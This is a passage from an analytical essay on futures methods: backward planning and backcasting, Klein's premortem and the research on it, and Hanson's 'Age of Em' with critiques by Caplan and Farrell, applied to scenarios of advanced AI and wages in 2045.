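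*Teach Students to Plan in Reverse, Study Suggests* (Iasevoli, 2018) describes two of the studies. In one, 53 American undergraduates received 15 activities for a real upcoming exam. Some arranged the activities backwards from their goal and others forwards from the first day. They then rated their motivation from 1 to 7, for example how much effort they would put into studying. In the other, 60 students at a Chinese business school did the same with 15 activities for an imagined job interview. In both studies, the backward planners intended to try harder. In further studies, students came up with the tasks themselves, and backward planners were again more motivated and received better grades. The benefits appeared only for goals with several steps.

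Backward planners also felt less time pressure and thought they were more likely to reach their goals. The plans themselves may explain little of this, because Peking University HSBC Business School's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School* reports that the effect appeared even when students had the same 15 activities and their plans looked alike. If the same is true of backcasting, working backwards can raise a group's confidence in a future without changing the steps toward it.

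A later master's thesis, Ünlü's *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning* (2024), partly supports this reading. Participants planned an event one month or six months away. Backward planners again expected more success and felt less time pressure, particularly for the later event. However, their plans were not significantly clearer, although Park and her colleagues had attributed the benefits to a clearer view of the tasks. Forward planning also felt easier.

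People often underestimate how long a task will take, and working backwards may make their estimates more realistic. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) found in four experiments that people who planned backwards predicted later completion times. Their predictions were also less biased in the experiment that checked them. But people planning for an exam or a project have done similar things before and control most of the steps. Nobody has experience of replacing wages across a country, and some of the people who would have to take part will resist. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether backcasting improves scenarios of advanced AI.

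### Whether starting from the end frees people from the present

Lempert and colleagues observe that people in futures exercises often cannot imagine a future very different from the present, and they recommend backcasting because it anchors people in a different future instead. Their argument has some merit, because a sceptical participant in a futures wheel can reject the first unfamiliar consequence and end that line of thought, while a backcasting group has already accepted an unfamiliar future and has to work out the steps that lead to it.

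However, present-day people also imagine the end state. In the workshop behind *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), participants pictured the world they wanted in ten years' time. They wished for shared prosperity, human connection, democratic governance and a healthy environment, and identified openness as a foundation for all of these. But people wanted these things long before advanced AI, and openness was the subject of the workshop. The wage example has the same weakness. It removes the dependence on wages but keeps money, landlords, national governments and the tax office, and the group never had to say why these should last. Organisers can supply a stranger end state, as RAND did, but participants may then spend their time rejecting it.

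Backcasting also doesn't estimate how likely the end state is. A group that finds a feasible path to 2045 has shown only that the chosen future is possible. Failure to find a path is weak evidence that it is impossible, because the group may have overlooked one.

Defenders can reply that backcasting is meant to find out whether a desirable future is feasible and what it would take, not to predict whether it will happen. A low probability may only mean that nobody has tried yet. A government with a forecast that most people will live on wages in 2045 still doesn't know whether it could arrange things differently. This reply is convincing as long as nobody presents the path as a forecast. But a ministry that has to divide its budget between preparations for several futures will still need to get probabilities from another source.

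The feasibility test is harder to apply to AI than to energy. Analysts of a soft energy path could estimate how much heat better insulation would save and how much electricity a country would still need. Participants in the RAND workshop had no comparable way to check whether a single AI tool can fairly combine the opinions of billions of people. The test works best on the parts of an AI scenario that involve known quantities, such as the cost of the public fund.

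People can also discover while backcasting that they don't want the future they started with. Some of the CEPS experts proposed paying a basic income to people who take part in local councils or community projects, and others immediately saw a danger of paternalism and social credit systems. In the RAND workshop, participants objected to the ten-hour week because some people enjoy their work and the status it brings. Both objections are good reasons to change the end state before anyone tries to bring it about, even though neither concerns whether it is likely or possible.

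## Premortems and prospective hindsight

A premortem starts from an imagined failure, unlike backcasting, which usually starts from an imagined success. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), a two-page magazine article, recommends the exercise to project teams, which are often too sure of their plans. The exercise might also work on images of the future, since someone who has never doubted that people will earn wages in 2045 may also be too sure.

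### Klein's procedure

The team meets once it knows the plan but can still change it.

1. The leader briefs everyone on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down alone every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and the group keeps going round until it has recorded them all.
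5. The project manager reviews the list afterwards and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem, the leader asks people what went wrong, as if the failure had already happened. They can't answer that nothing much will go wrong, as they could if the leader asked what might go wrong in an ordinary review.

*Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* is a 2017 guide from EFCOG, an association of US Department of Energy contractors. It makes the failure more vivid by having the facilitator describe a project so disastrous that team members avoid each other's eyes in the street. It also recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who is likely to challenge the team's view of it.

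Klein gives two reasons why a premortem should work. The first is prospective hindsight, in which people imagine that an event has already happened, so they can concentrate on explaining it instead of arguing about whether it will happen. The second is that a premortem gives people permission to dissent. Criticising a colleague's plan can seem disloyal, but once the leader has told the team to assume the plan has failed, finding the cause is everyone's job.

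His examples mostly illustrate the second reason. In a premortem on software for military planners, a man who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. The developers had already written a fast shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another premortem, a senior executive noticed that the team would have too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time limits during the 90-minute kickoff meeting. McDermott (2023) recalls a class on premortems in which Klein showed the agenda and asked for comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events.

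If premortems work mostly because people treat the outcome as certain, they should also help a person working alone, but they should help mainly in groups with a boss and a favoured plan if permission to dissent matters most.

### The 30 per cent claim

Klein supports prospective hindsight with a single 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that prospective hindsight makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. In *The premortem*, Collins describes a narrower finding, that people who imagined an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

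A longer list of reasons does not necessarily contain more correct ones. Suppose one team lists ten reasons why a project might fail, and another imagines that the project has already failed and lists 13 reasons why. If both lists contain the same four real weaknesses, the second team has 30 per cent more reasons to check but has found no more of the project's weaknesses. Because the failure is imagined, it also has no true cause to check the reasons against.

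Later users of the method have changed the claim further. EFCOG cites Klein's article for an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks, but this presents an average as a maximum and substitutes risks for the reasons that people listed. An article from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, is closer to the finding. It says that people generally find it easier to develop plausible reasons for a future event if they imagine that it has already occurred.

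"Already occurred" also implies both that the event is certain and that it is in the past. An experimenter can separate the two ideas by giving different groups different instructions.

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Looking back from 2045 | The scenario proved wrong. Why? | The scenario may have proved wrong. Why might it have? |
| Looking ahead to 2045 | The scenario will prove wrong. Why will it? | The scenario may prove wrong. Why might it? |

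If certainty alone produces the extra reasons, the two instructions in the left-hand column should work equally well, and a group would not need to pretend to live in 2045. But looking back may have its own effect. In *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* (1992), participants imagined succeeding or failing in the past, present or future. The paper concludes that the causes people give change in stability over time. For an exam result, lasting ability is a stable cause and a bad day is an unstable one. The choice of tense may therefore affect which causes a group names as well as how many.

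### Effects on confidence

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak. The students worked under five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem condition.

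The comparison with the cons-only list is the most informative, because both groups looked for weaknesses but only the premortem group took failure as certain. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott varied the imagined outcome instead. They gave 53 students a university's plan to make everyone change their email password within five days of a security breach. Some imagined that the plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell more in the group that imagined failure than in the other two (effect size 0.81, large by the usual standards). The change in confidence did not differ significantly between those two groups. The two experiments suggest that people lose confidence when they explain a failure, and lose more when they treat the failure as certain.

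Keysor and colleagues also compared students who did the premortem alone with students who did it in groups, and found no significant difference in confidence. This fits the idea that treating failure as certain can work without a group, but the sample was only 43 students. They had no boss in the room and little reason to keep quiet about a password policy, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether a premortem helps people voice doubts they are afraid to raise.

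Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer ran much larger studies, with 2,345 online participants in all. *Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports a pilot and three studies whose analyses they planned in advance. Of the participants, 937 predicted basketball playoff results, 708 made fantasy football predictions, 615 set themselves health goals and 85 solved anagrams. Participants in the premortem condition imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no such exercise.

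The premortem again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. Part of that gap could come from imagining success raising people's confidence, so the neutral comparisons are more useful. The premortem also led participants to blame their imagined failure more often on things they could not control, such as luck or the weather, than on their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than the others to do anything that might improve their results, such as research or revising a prediction.

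A premortem may lower a group's confidence in a plan even if the group finds no good reason to doubt it. Fischhoff and Beyth describe how people who learn that an event happened come to see it as more inevitable than it seemed beforehand. They call this "creeping determinism" and suggest that trying to make sense of an outcome draws attention to the facts that fit it. If the same thing happens with an imagined failure, explaining that failure can lead a group to abandon a sound plan.

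### Effects on the risks people find

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff came closest to testing whether a premortem produces better reasons in *How to catch a black swan* (2016). They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had exploded only on contact. They based the plan on a historical case in which the people responsible had missed some potentially catastrophic risks. Random teams of four to six spent 45 minutes on either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics then scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique had produced it.

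The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored above 70 on both scales, and proposed more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the risks that people had missed in the historical case. This last result is unusual because it measures accuracy against the historical record. However, 101 people in teams of that size make only about 17 to 25 teams, and all of them worked on one case. Gallop (2018) reports in his dissertation on the same comparison, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, that the premortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests, so presumably not in all. The panel's quality score also required plausibility, which may have excluded sound but unfamiliar risks.

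*Premortem light* reports on a quicker version. About 50 army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, using the premortem for half and their usual way of checking plans for the rest. With the premortem, the teams made fewer errors, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer overall. Unlike most premortem studies, this one measured actual performance, but on tasks where the cadets saw within minutes whether a plan worked.

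Further experiments at Michigan Technological University compared the premortem with imagining the worst case. When 72 people assessed their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons but different kinds. When 82 people assessed a complex and unfamiliar plan, those who did the premortem gave more reasons. Whether a premortem produces more reasons therefore seems to depend on the task and on the method it replaces.

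EFCOG makes a stronger claim, that premortems elicit risks far more efficiently than other techniques, but its evidence is weaker. It analysed 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, in which participants listed 1,232 risks. Of the 425 risks that projects later entered in their official registers, 313 (74 per cent) came from a premortem. But the premortem always came first, so participants could list the obvious risks before any other method was used. Later reviews found the other 112 risks, and about the same proportion of these were serious as of those found in premortems.

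A longer list may also have little effect on the plan. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams with 68 members through a premortem early in a year-long project. The teams averaged 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to address them. One of the main reasons was that their games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths. Most teams proposed solutions, but few simplified their designs. The study had no comparison group, so some teams might have simplified even less without the premortem.

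### A premortem on the baseline scenario

Unlike a plan, the baseline scenario has no goal that would tell a team what failure means, so the nearest equivalent to failure is that the scenario proves wrong. Suppose a leader at a finance ministry reads out the scenario, with its three-day week, wages, national taxes and AI doctors. She then says, "It is 2045 and the baseline scenario proved wrong. Why?" Eight officials write their answers alone and read them out in turn.

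The officials sort the answers by rewriting the scenario to fit each one, changing as little as possible. If they need to alter only a number, a date or a qualification, the answer has changed a detail. If other parts of the scenario stop making sense, the answer has overturned an assumption.

| Answer | Result | What happens to the rest of the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People wanted more money and work four days a week | Changed detail | "Three" becomes "four" |
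| A human doctor must sign every diagnosis | Changed detail | AI doctors get a supervisor |
| A banking crisis delayed everything by ten years | Changed detail | "2045" becomes "2055" |
| Companies have no human staff, and people live on rents and public payments | Overturned assumption | Wages, the working week and taxes on earnings all go |
| AI companies run the cities, provide the police and charge residents a fee | Overturned assumption | National governments have little left to tax or govern |
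| The scenario came true in 2033 and was out of date by 2035 | Overturned assumption | No single description can cover the period |

Some answers are hard to classify. For example, a law that reserved every job for humans would keep wages and firms but remove the reason for the short working week. The officials do not need to agree on its category, as long as they follow the law's effects through the whole scenario.

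For each overturned assumption, the officials then look for a reason the original feature would last. For example, national governments might keep the police because voters would never let a company make arrests. If the officials can't find a reason, they write a second scenario without that feature. This replaces Klein's last step, in which the project manager repairs the plan. No one is in charge of the world in 2045 as a manager is in charge of a project, and adding exceptions to the scenario ("unless there is a banking crisis") would only make it longer.

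The leader's announcement is weak because the scenario makes so many separate claims that at least one will probably prove wrong. Its failure is then hardly a surprise, and "four days" is enough to explain it. Klein avoids this problem by announcing a spectacular failure. The ministry could do the same by adding that anyone who relied on the scenario in 2026 had prepared for the wrong world. In a second round, the leader could declare that none of the first answers was the cause. This would rule out the explanations that come to mind most easily, although nobody appears to have tested such a round.

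### Familiar causes for an unfamiliar failure

Even a spectacular failure can have ordinary causes, and people explain it with causes they already know. The game developers cited poor execution, poor communication and too much complexity, which are familiar problems to anyone who has worked on software.

Two premortems on a system that did not exist yet had more mixed results. Bettin, Steelman and colleagues describe them in *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*. The system was a tablet that rural libraries would lend to people with almost no computer experience so they could talk to human tutors by video. In about an hour and a half, the six team members listed 30 failures and 33 solutions, 15 of which no one on the team had considered before. Most of the failures were familiar, such as a flat battery, a lost charger or a dropped connection.

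But a few answers overturned assumptions. The team realised that it had worked only with librarians who were enthusiastic about the tutoring programme, and that others might make the tablet sound difficult. It also realised that the system could work as designed and still fail because people lost interest. A premortem can therefore challenge assumptions as well as change details. However, the team already knew libraries, tablets and nervous learners, and nobody has comparable experience of people in 2045. Bettin and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to look for risks in their own fields and that a premortem does not guarantee a complete list.

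Gandhi and colleagues found that participants protected their view of themselves by blaming outside events. This side effect could be a particular problem with scenarios, because a writer could say that everything would have come true if a war or a banking crisis had not intervened. Such explanations are often reasonable, but they leave wages, firms and governments unexamined. This concern is an inference from findings about sport and health goals, and someone with no stake in the scenario may feel no need to defend it.

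People may also find fewer causes because 2045 is so distant. The Institute for Public Relations summarises a study in which participants who thought about an event more abstractly identified fewer possible causes and felt more certain about why it had happened. Kane, Van Boven and McGraw found that people tend to describe future actions more abstractly than past ones. A group looking back from 2045 might name only "politics" or "technology" as causes. The leader could ask who first noticed that the scenario was wrong, in which year, and what they saw.

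Permission to dissent will probably help less here than it does with a project. In Klein's cases, someone in the room already knew the missing fact and only had to say it. An official at the ministry can't know such a fact about 2045, but she may have an opinion that she keeps to herself, for example that her ministry will have no income tax to collect, or that AI systems will never do most office work. The Atlantic Council article describes the closest practical experience, a couple of dozen reviews of military concepts and strategies between 2002 and 2007. The co-author who led them reports that a premortem always taught the reviewers and their sponsors something new. However, he does not compare it with other ways of reviewing a strategy, and experts can easily learn something new in a day's work.

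### When lower confidence is an improvement

None of these experiments used a scenario about society decades from now, so the effect on confidence in AI scenarios is also an inference. If the effect does carry over, it will help only people who were too confident before the premortem. Suppose a group puts the chance that most working-age Germans will live mainly on wages in 2045 at 60 per cent, then lowers it to 40 per cent after a premortem. The group's expected Brier score improves from 0.30 to 0.22 if forecasts like this one come true 30 per cent of the time, but worsens from 0.20 to 0.32 if they come true 80 per cent of the time. The group cannot know in advance which case it is in.

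The result also depends on which scenario the group examines. A premortem on the baseline scenario would work against familiarity bias, but one on a scenario in which nobody earns wages would probably strengthen it. Participants could easily explain that scenario's failure by saying that voters objected, companies adapted and people went back to their old habits, and they might leave more confident in the baseline.

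A group can reduce this problem by holding a premortem on each of its scenarios and recording its probability estimates before and after. It can also imagine that each scenario came true and explain why, as some of the students did with the password plan. Klein now teaches similar variations in *The Power of Pre-mortems*, an online course from ShadowBox Training. They include a "Success Scan" for planning towards goals and a "Double-Barreled" version that weighs the risks of a plan against those of inaction. The second would suit the finance ministry, which could otherwise list many ways for a new tax on AI companies to fail without considering what happens in 2045 if it relies on income tax alone.

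## Extrapolating from social-science theory: Hanson's Age of Em

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, assumed a single new technology and used standard social science to work out what society would follow, including its wages, cities, friendships and religions. The technology is the brain emulation, or "em", a computer copy of a particular person's brain that responds to the world as that person would. Hanson took his causes from the academic literature, whereas participants in a premortem explain an imagined outcome with whatever causes occur to them.

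### One technology and a rule

Hanson expects ems to require fast, cheap computers and brain scanners, along with good models of brain cells, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book. Nobody would have to understand how a brain produces thought. Hanson told the science writer Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that engineers only need to know how each type of cell processes signals.

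Engineers who can copy a brain without understanding it cannot redesign it much, so ems keep human habits and findings about humans still apply to them, as the method requires. Hanson picked ems partly for this reason. In a 2026 interview with Info-Tech Research Group (*Robin Hanson*), he said that the range of possible AI systems is vast, but that ems are much easier to predict because people already know so much about human brains.

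Hanson's rule is to describe what is likely "if no special effort is made to avoid it", a passage his colleague Bryan Caplan quotes in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. Hanson argues that people can't sensibly decide how to change the future until they know what will happen if they don't intervene. He also sees a taboo against discussing what happens if society fails to solve a problem, except as a warning. The rule counters one source of present-anchoring, since writers may keep wages in the baseline scenario only because losing them would be bad and they assume somebody would prevent it.

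However, the rule doesn't define "special effort". Courts, contracts and police take constant effort today, and Hanson assumes that something like them will continue. In Lifeboat Foundation's *Robin Hanson (part 2)*, an interviewer who once debated him objects that the economics depends on non-economic choices, such as private law and punishment. This is a fair criticism, because a law that lets owners delete ems is as much a policy as one that forbids it. Anyone using the method should therefore list the laws they assume and give a reason for each.

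### From cheap copies to subsistence wages

Hanson's central argument builds on Thomas Malthus's 1798 claim that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, but an employer who needs another em can rent a computer and copy one who already does the job well. As long as the wage exceeds the cost of running a copy, somebody gains by making one more. Each new copy competes for the same work and pushes the wage down until it is close to that cost.

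Suppose one million accountants each earn 60,000 euros a year, an em accountant costs 3,000 euros a year to run, and the wage halves whenever the number of accountants doubles.

| Accountants | Yearly wage (euros) | Yearly gain from one more copy (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60,000 | 57,000 |
| 2 million | 30,000 | 27,000 |
| 4 million | 15,000 | 12,000 |
| 10 million | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| 20 million | 3,000 | 0 |

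A human accountant who needs 15,000 euros for food and rent can't live on the wage once there are more than four million accountants. If wages fell more slowly as accountants multiplied, there would be more ems, but the wage would still settle at 3,000 euros. If the copies made computer chips scarce, the running cost and the wage would both rise, and the extra money would go to the owners of the chips.

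Talented workers would also earn little extra, because employers can copy a brilliant lawyer as easily as a mediocre one. Hanson expects wages to differ mainly by the cost of training. Employers would then hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today, when lawyers are expensive. Wages would become more equal, though wealth might not.

Hanson assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that ems have not organised to avoid competing with each other. The first assumption could hold even if very few people were willing. If 999 of 1,000 scanned people refused to live on 3,000 euros, and the last was a competent accountant who agreed, her copies could fill every accounting job. For the same reason, a union of ems would fail unless it included every capable original. A government could prevent this competition, for instance by limiting the number of copies, but Hanson's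 rule excludes such a law because it would count as special effort.

Even Caplan, who rejects much of the book, accepts this step. He calls the Malthusian model "a colossal failure for centuries" when applied to biological humans, but thinks it works for minds that people can copy like software. The derivation is persuasive because it assumes only cheap copying, competition and no law against either.

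### Growth, cities and clans

Hanson expects the em economy to grow rapidly because its workers can be made in factories. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and his working estimate for the em economy is one month. Caplan quotes Hanson's two arguments in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. The first is that 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. The second is that farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

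Hanson admits that the historical argument is only a weak clue. It relies on two earlier jumps, and in *Caplan Debate Status* he puts each at more than a factor of fifty. A factor of fifty would give a doubling time of 3.6 months, while monthly doubling needs a factor of 180, so the forecast depends heavily on how historians measure growth in periods without statistics.

Caplan thinks bottlenecks such as zoning, regulation and natural resources would slow growth long before that. People would also have to do any crucial task that ems did badly, and they would work at human speed. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that one could have used the same argument to rule out the earlier jumps, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. This is a good reason to expect some obstacles to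 fall. But the economy can't keep doubling every month if it needs even one input that has no substitute and can double only once a year.

Hanson's forecast about cities depends on how fast ems run. An em that runs a thousand times faster than a person lives through almost three years in a day. Light takes about a fiftieth of a second to cross the Atlantic, which would feel like 20 seconds to that em, so fast ems who work together have to be near each other. Traffic congestion limits the size of today's cities, but ems can meet in virtual reality without travelling. Hanson therefore expects most of them to live in a few huge cities, or perhaps only one. Their computers would give off a lot of heat, so he places the cities near the poles and the sea, with the first one possibly in Norway.

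Caplan objects that telecommuting has so far done little to change cities, and that virtual beings have fewer social reasons to live close together. Hanson replies in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that virtual meetings are almost as good as real ones for ems, but only over short distances. Perhaps 20 per cent of ems would also do physical work, and all ems would need people or machines to look after their hardware. The argument from communication delays is convincing for fast ems who must confer constantly, but much less so for an em who works alone.

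Employers would copy only the most productive people, so Hanson expects the whole population to be copies of a few hundred originals, or perhaps a thousand. All copies of one original form a clan, which could have billions of members with the same early memories. Clans specialise in certain work, and employers copy entire successful teams. A busy em can split off a "spur", a copy that works on one task for a couple of hours and then ends. Ems are most productive at a subjective age of around 50. Later their minds become inflexible, and they retire to slow, cheap computers or are erased. A summary of Hanson's talk *The Age of Em* also describes a class hierarchy based on how fast an em's mind runs, and religious attitudes like those of farming societies.

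The era might last only a year or two of calendar time, which an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience as one or two thousand years. Hanson expects a different era to follow but says little about it.

### What he changes and what he keeps

Compared with the baseline scenario, Hanson's society differs from the present in several ways. Most humans live on investments because they can't compete for wages. Most workers never fall physically ill. Erasing a copy made a few hours ago is a rather small loss. The economy doubles every month, so it grows about four thousandfold in a year. Other features would be familiar to any office worker, and Hanson justifies some of them better than others.

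| Kept feature | Hanson's reason | Theory or default |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, money and law | They are useful innovations, whoever uses them | Theory, but it doesn't settle which laws |
| Long hours of work | Low wages leave most ems no choice | Theory, from the wage derivation |
| Human personality | An em copies it, and brains are hard to redesign | Follows from the chosen technology |
| Virtual offices, bedrooms and bars | Familiar places prompt suitable behaviour | Some psychology, some habit |
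| Loyalty to brands | Shoppers today stay loyal for a long time | Default, supported by a study |
| Human ownership of wealth | Ems may depend on the same legal and financial systems | Partly theory, and he calls it a hope |

In the 2026 interview, Hanson groups trade, money and law with language and cities as inventions that will last because they let people do much more. This is a reason to expect trade in 2045, but a weaker reason to expect today's firms to survive, since trade can go on without them.

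The brand example shows that a forecast can stay anchored to the present even when it cites academic research. A study of today's shoppers may not explain the pattern it records, and the pattern may disappear when its cause does. One of Hanson's critics mentions a similar passage, in which Hanson suggests that lesbian ems might earn more because lesbian women do now. If employers today pay some women less because they expect them to take time off for children, the difference would disappear among ems, who rarely raise children. A user of the method therefore needs to know why a finding holds before applying it to a different society.

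### Which humans, and whether they would be free

Caplan's most important objection is that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, by which he means humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and keep the copies as slaves. He argues on Econlib (2016) that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources frightening them. In another Econlib post, he writes that he thinks employers have only one selfish reason, law and morality aside, not to enslave workers, which is that they can't tell how much each worker is capable of. With ems, they could find out by making a few dozen copies, threatening them with death and recording their results. They could then punish any copy that did worse.

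Caplan estimated on Econlib that, if this is right, at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details are wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan drew the pages from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and lowered his estimate to 80 per cent. Hanson counted 23 quoted passages and set aside four, which he thought Caplan had misread or had not really judged. Of the other 19, Caplan rejected 12, or 63 per cent. Six of those rejections came from his belief that ems would be robot-like, and without those six he would have rejected a little under a third of the 19. Much of the dispute is therefore about what ems would want. The percentages measure how far two economists agree, since there are no ems to check the claims against.

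Hanson replied that most people in history have not been slaves, and that threats of pain seem to help only with routine, physical work. He thinks the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates with torture. He also pointed out that the first scans would destroy the original brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will.

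Caplan had already noted that employers who hurt free workers lose them, so the rarity of pain in modern workplaces is weak evidence about workers who can't quit. His example was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed to build a bomb in time. He is right about the modern evidence. But he cites no research showing that docile people do the best creative work, and Hanson found none when he looked. No employer has ever been able to copy and test a worker, so both men are extrapolating from cases that don't closely match ems.

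The wage derivation holds whether ems are free or enslaved. A slave em needs the same 3,000 euros' worth of computing as a free one, and competition between owners would push the price of its work down to that level. The book's predictions about self-governing clans, retirement savings and most of em social life depend much more on whether ems are free.

Human retirees' property would be at risk if ems were free and human-like. Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing it, and calculates a risk of about 40 per cent per human year. That figure requires roughly 100 em generations per human year. If ems ran a thousand times faster than humans and a generation took 25 em years, there would be 40 generations and the risk would be about 18 per cent, which is still far too high for retirees to rely on their property being safe. Hanson replied that he had offered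 a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. After debating Caplan in 2016, he clarified in an Econlib comment that he had meant to put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30 per cent at most.

### Prediction, fiction and familiar minds

The political scientist Henry Farrell doubts that social science can support such specific forecasts. In Washington Monthly, he argues that Hanson assumes competition will quickly produce efficient arrangements. Farrell thinks that in real markets, organisations become alike at least as much through politics and people's preference for others like themselves as through competition. He believes social scientists can identify the forces that limit the range of possible futures, but can't predict which one will happen.

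Farrell's example of a neglected possibility is Hannu Rajaniemi's fiction, in which emulated minds are everywhere but live in vast hierarchies of exploitation, and the technology that produces them can also reshape and break them. The comparison with Hanson is useful because both start from almost the same technology. If a single ruler controlled the scanners and the computers, no competing employer would push down em wages, and Hanson's wage derivation would fail. His theory therefore supports a conditional claim about what happens if many owners compete.

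In *Social Science Critics*, Hanson defends his approach by arguing that economic theory already works reasonably well for very different countries and for people who lived thousands of years ago. He also argues that economists already model agents stranger than ems, since the agents in their models are selfish, perfectly rational and never forget anything. This defence works well for supply and demand, but it does little to support his claims about love and religion, which rest on studies of particular human beings.

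Farrell also sees little difference between Hanson's results and good science fiction, since both enrich a reader's sense of what might happen. Caplan uses a similar description, "hard social science fiction", as praise. Hanson does give readers an argument they can examine and modify, which novelists rarely do. Caplan, for example, could replace the assumption about personality and work out a different society. Hanson also sets a modest standard for success. He said in 2026 that if 100 books about the future are worth having, one of them can describe a future with a 1 per cent chance. He gives the em scenario at least that chance, though each further detail is less likely.

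Other critics find ems too human. *A review of "Age of Em" by Robin Hanson*, a blog post, calls the book unimaginative and complains that Hanson simply copied cities and offices from the present. It also asks why ems should age mentally, or lose their drive when their sex drive weakens, since they have no hormones. The hormone objection rests on a misunderstanding of the technology, because a copy that left out the effects of hormones would not behave like the original person.

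Hanson quotes stronger versions of the complaint. Rafal Smigrodzki argues that an em who understood its own mind could make millions of copies and test a different change on each. J Storrs Hall observes that Hanson chose the one kind of uploading in which today's social science still applies. Hanson replies that the brain is like a large, old piece of software that nobody designed to be easy to change, so useful redesign would be slow.

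This is a real reason for keeping human personality, so the feature is not present-anchored as it stands. But Hanson's forecasts of speed and growth make the reason harder to defend. Fast ems would have a thousand years of research time in a single calendar year, and redesign would have to stay difficult throughout for the reason to hold. Hall's observation also applies to the method in general, since choosing a technology because existing theory can handle it tends to produce a future with familiar people in it.

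### When the workers are not emulations

Language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text, are not copies of anyone's brain. The blog review had already objected that AI research was not heading towards brain scans, and compared this to engineers building aeroplanes without copying birds. In 2026, Hanson conceded that ems are not obviously the first kind of AI to expect, though he still saw a substantial chance that they would be the first to reach human level. He now fears that the em future will arrive later than he had hoped, and thinks language models could still develop in a vast number of ways.

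If other AI systems reach human level first, ems will arrive in a society that AI has already transformed. Hanson's procedure of changing one technology and using standard theory to work out the rest would then start from the wrong society. But he doesn't think rapid growth depends on ems. He argues in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that the economy could double every few months once AI-run factories can make human-level AI systems, whether these are ems or descend from language models.

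Farrell has more recently questioned whether language models are like workers. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) contrasts the view in its title with debates about whether these models are intelligent, autonomous agents. If a model mainly helps people find and rearrange what other people have written, copying it does not add another accountant, and the wage derivation does not apply. The derivation requires a system that can do most of a job without supervision.

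Suppose developers can copy such systems, but the systems have no human motives. Hanson's conclusion about wages then becomes a conclusion about the price of AI work. It depends on competition between the companies selling AI systems, rather than on workers accepting low pay and not organising. If several companies sell similar AI accountants, the price falls towards 3,000 euros a year. If only one does, it can charge just under the 60,000 euros that a human accountant costs and keep the difference.

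This is a serious problem for the wages in the baseline scenario. Hanson expects humans to earn money mainly by serving other humans directly, so the scenario's author would have to explain what people do on their three working days. The taxes would probably change too. Caplan expects humans to tax ems, which would discourage them from working. A tax on AI systems without motives could not make them work less willingly, but it could discourage investors from paying for more chips.

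Rapid growth depends on physical production as well as AI thinking. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* emphasises the number of minds, with billions and then trillions of AI researchers and entrepreneurs in place of millions of human ones. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect the economy to double every year or two, much more slowly than Hanson's em economy but far faster than today's. The podcast Justified Posteriors covers a model with separate intelligence and physical sectors, in which output and wages level off however far AI scales. Monthly doubling would therefore require machines that do physical work, such as building factories and mining copper, as readily as AI systems write reports.

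Some reasons for large cities also remain, since AI systems that constantly exchange messages still benefit from short distances and their computers still need cooling. But this produces clusters of data centres that don't need virtual places to socialise. Something like clans would survive as well, because developers have good reason to make many copies of a few successful models. The copies would share strengths and mistakes but might not feel any loyalty to one another.

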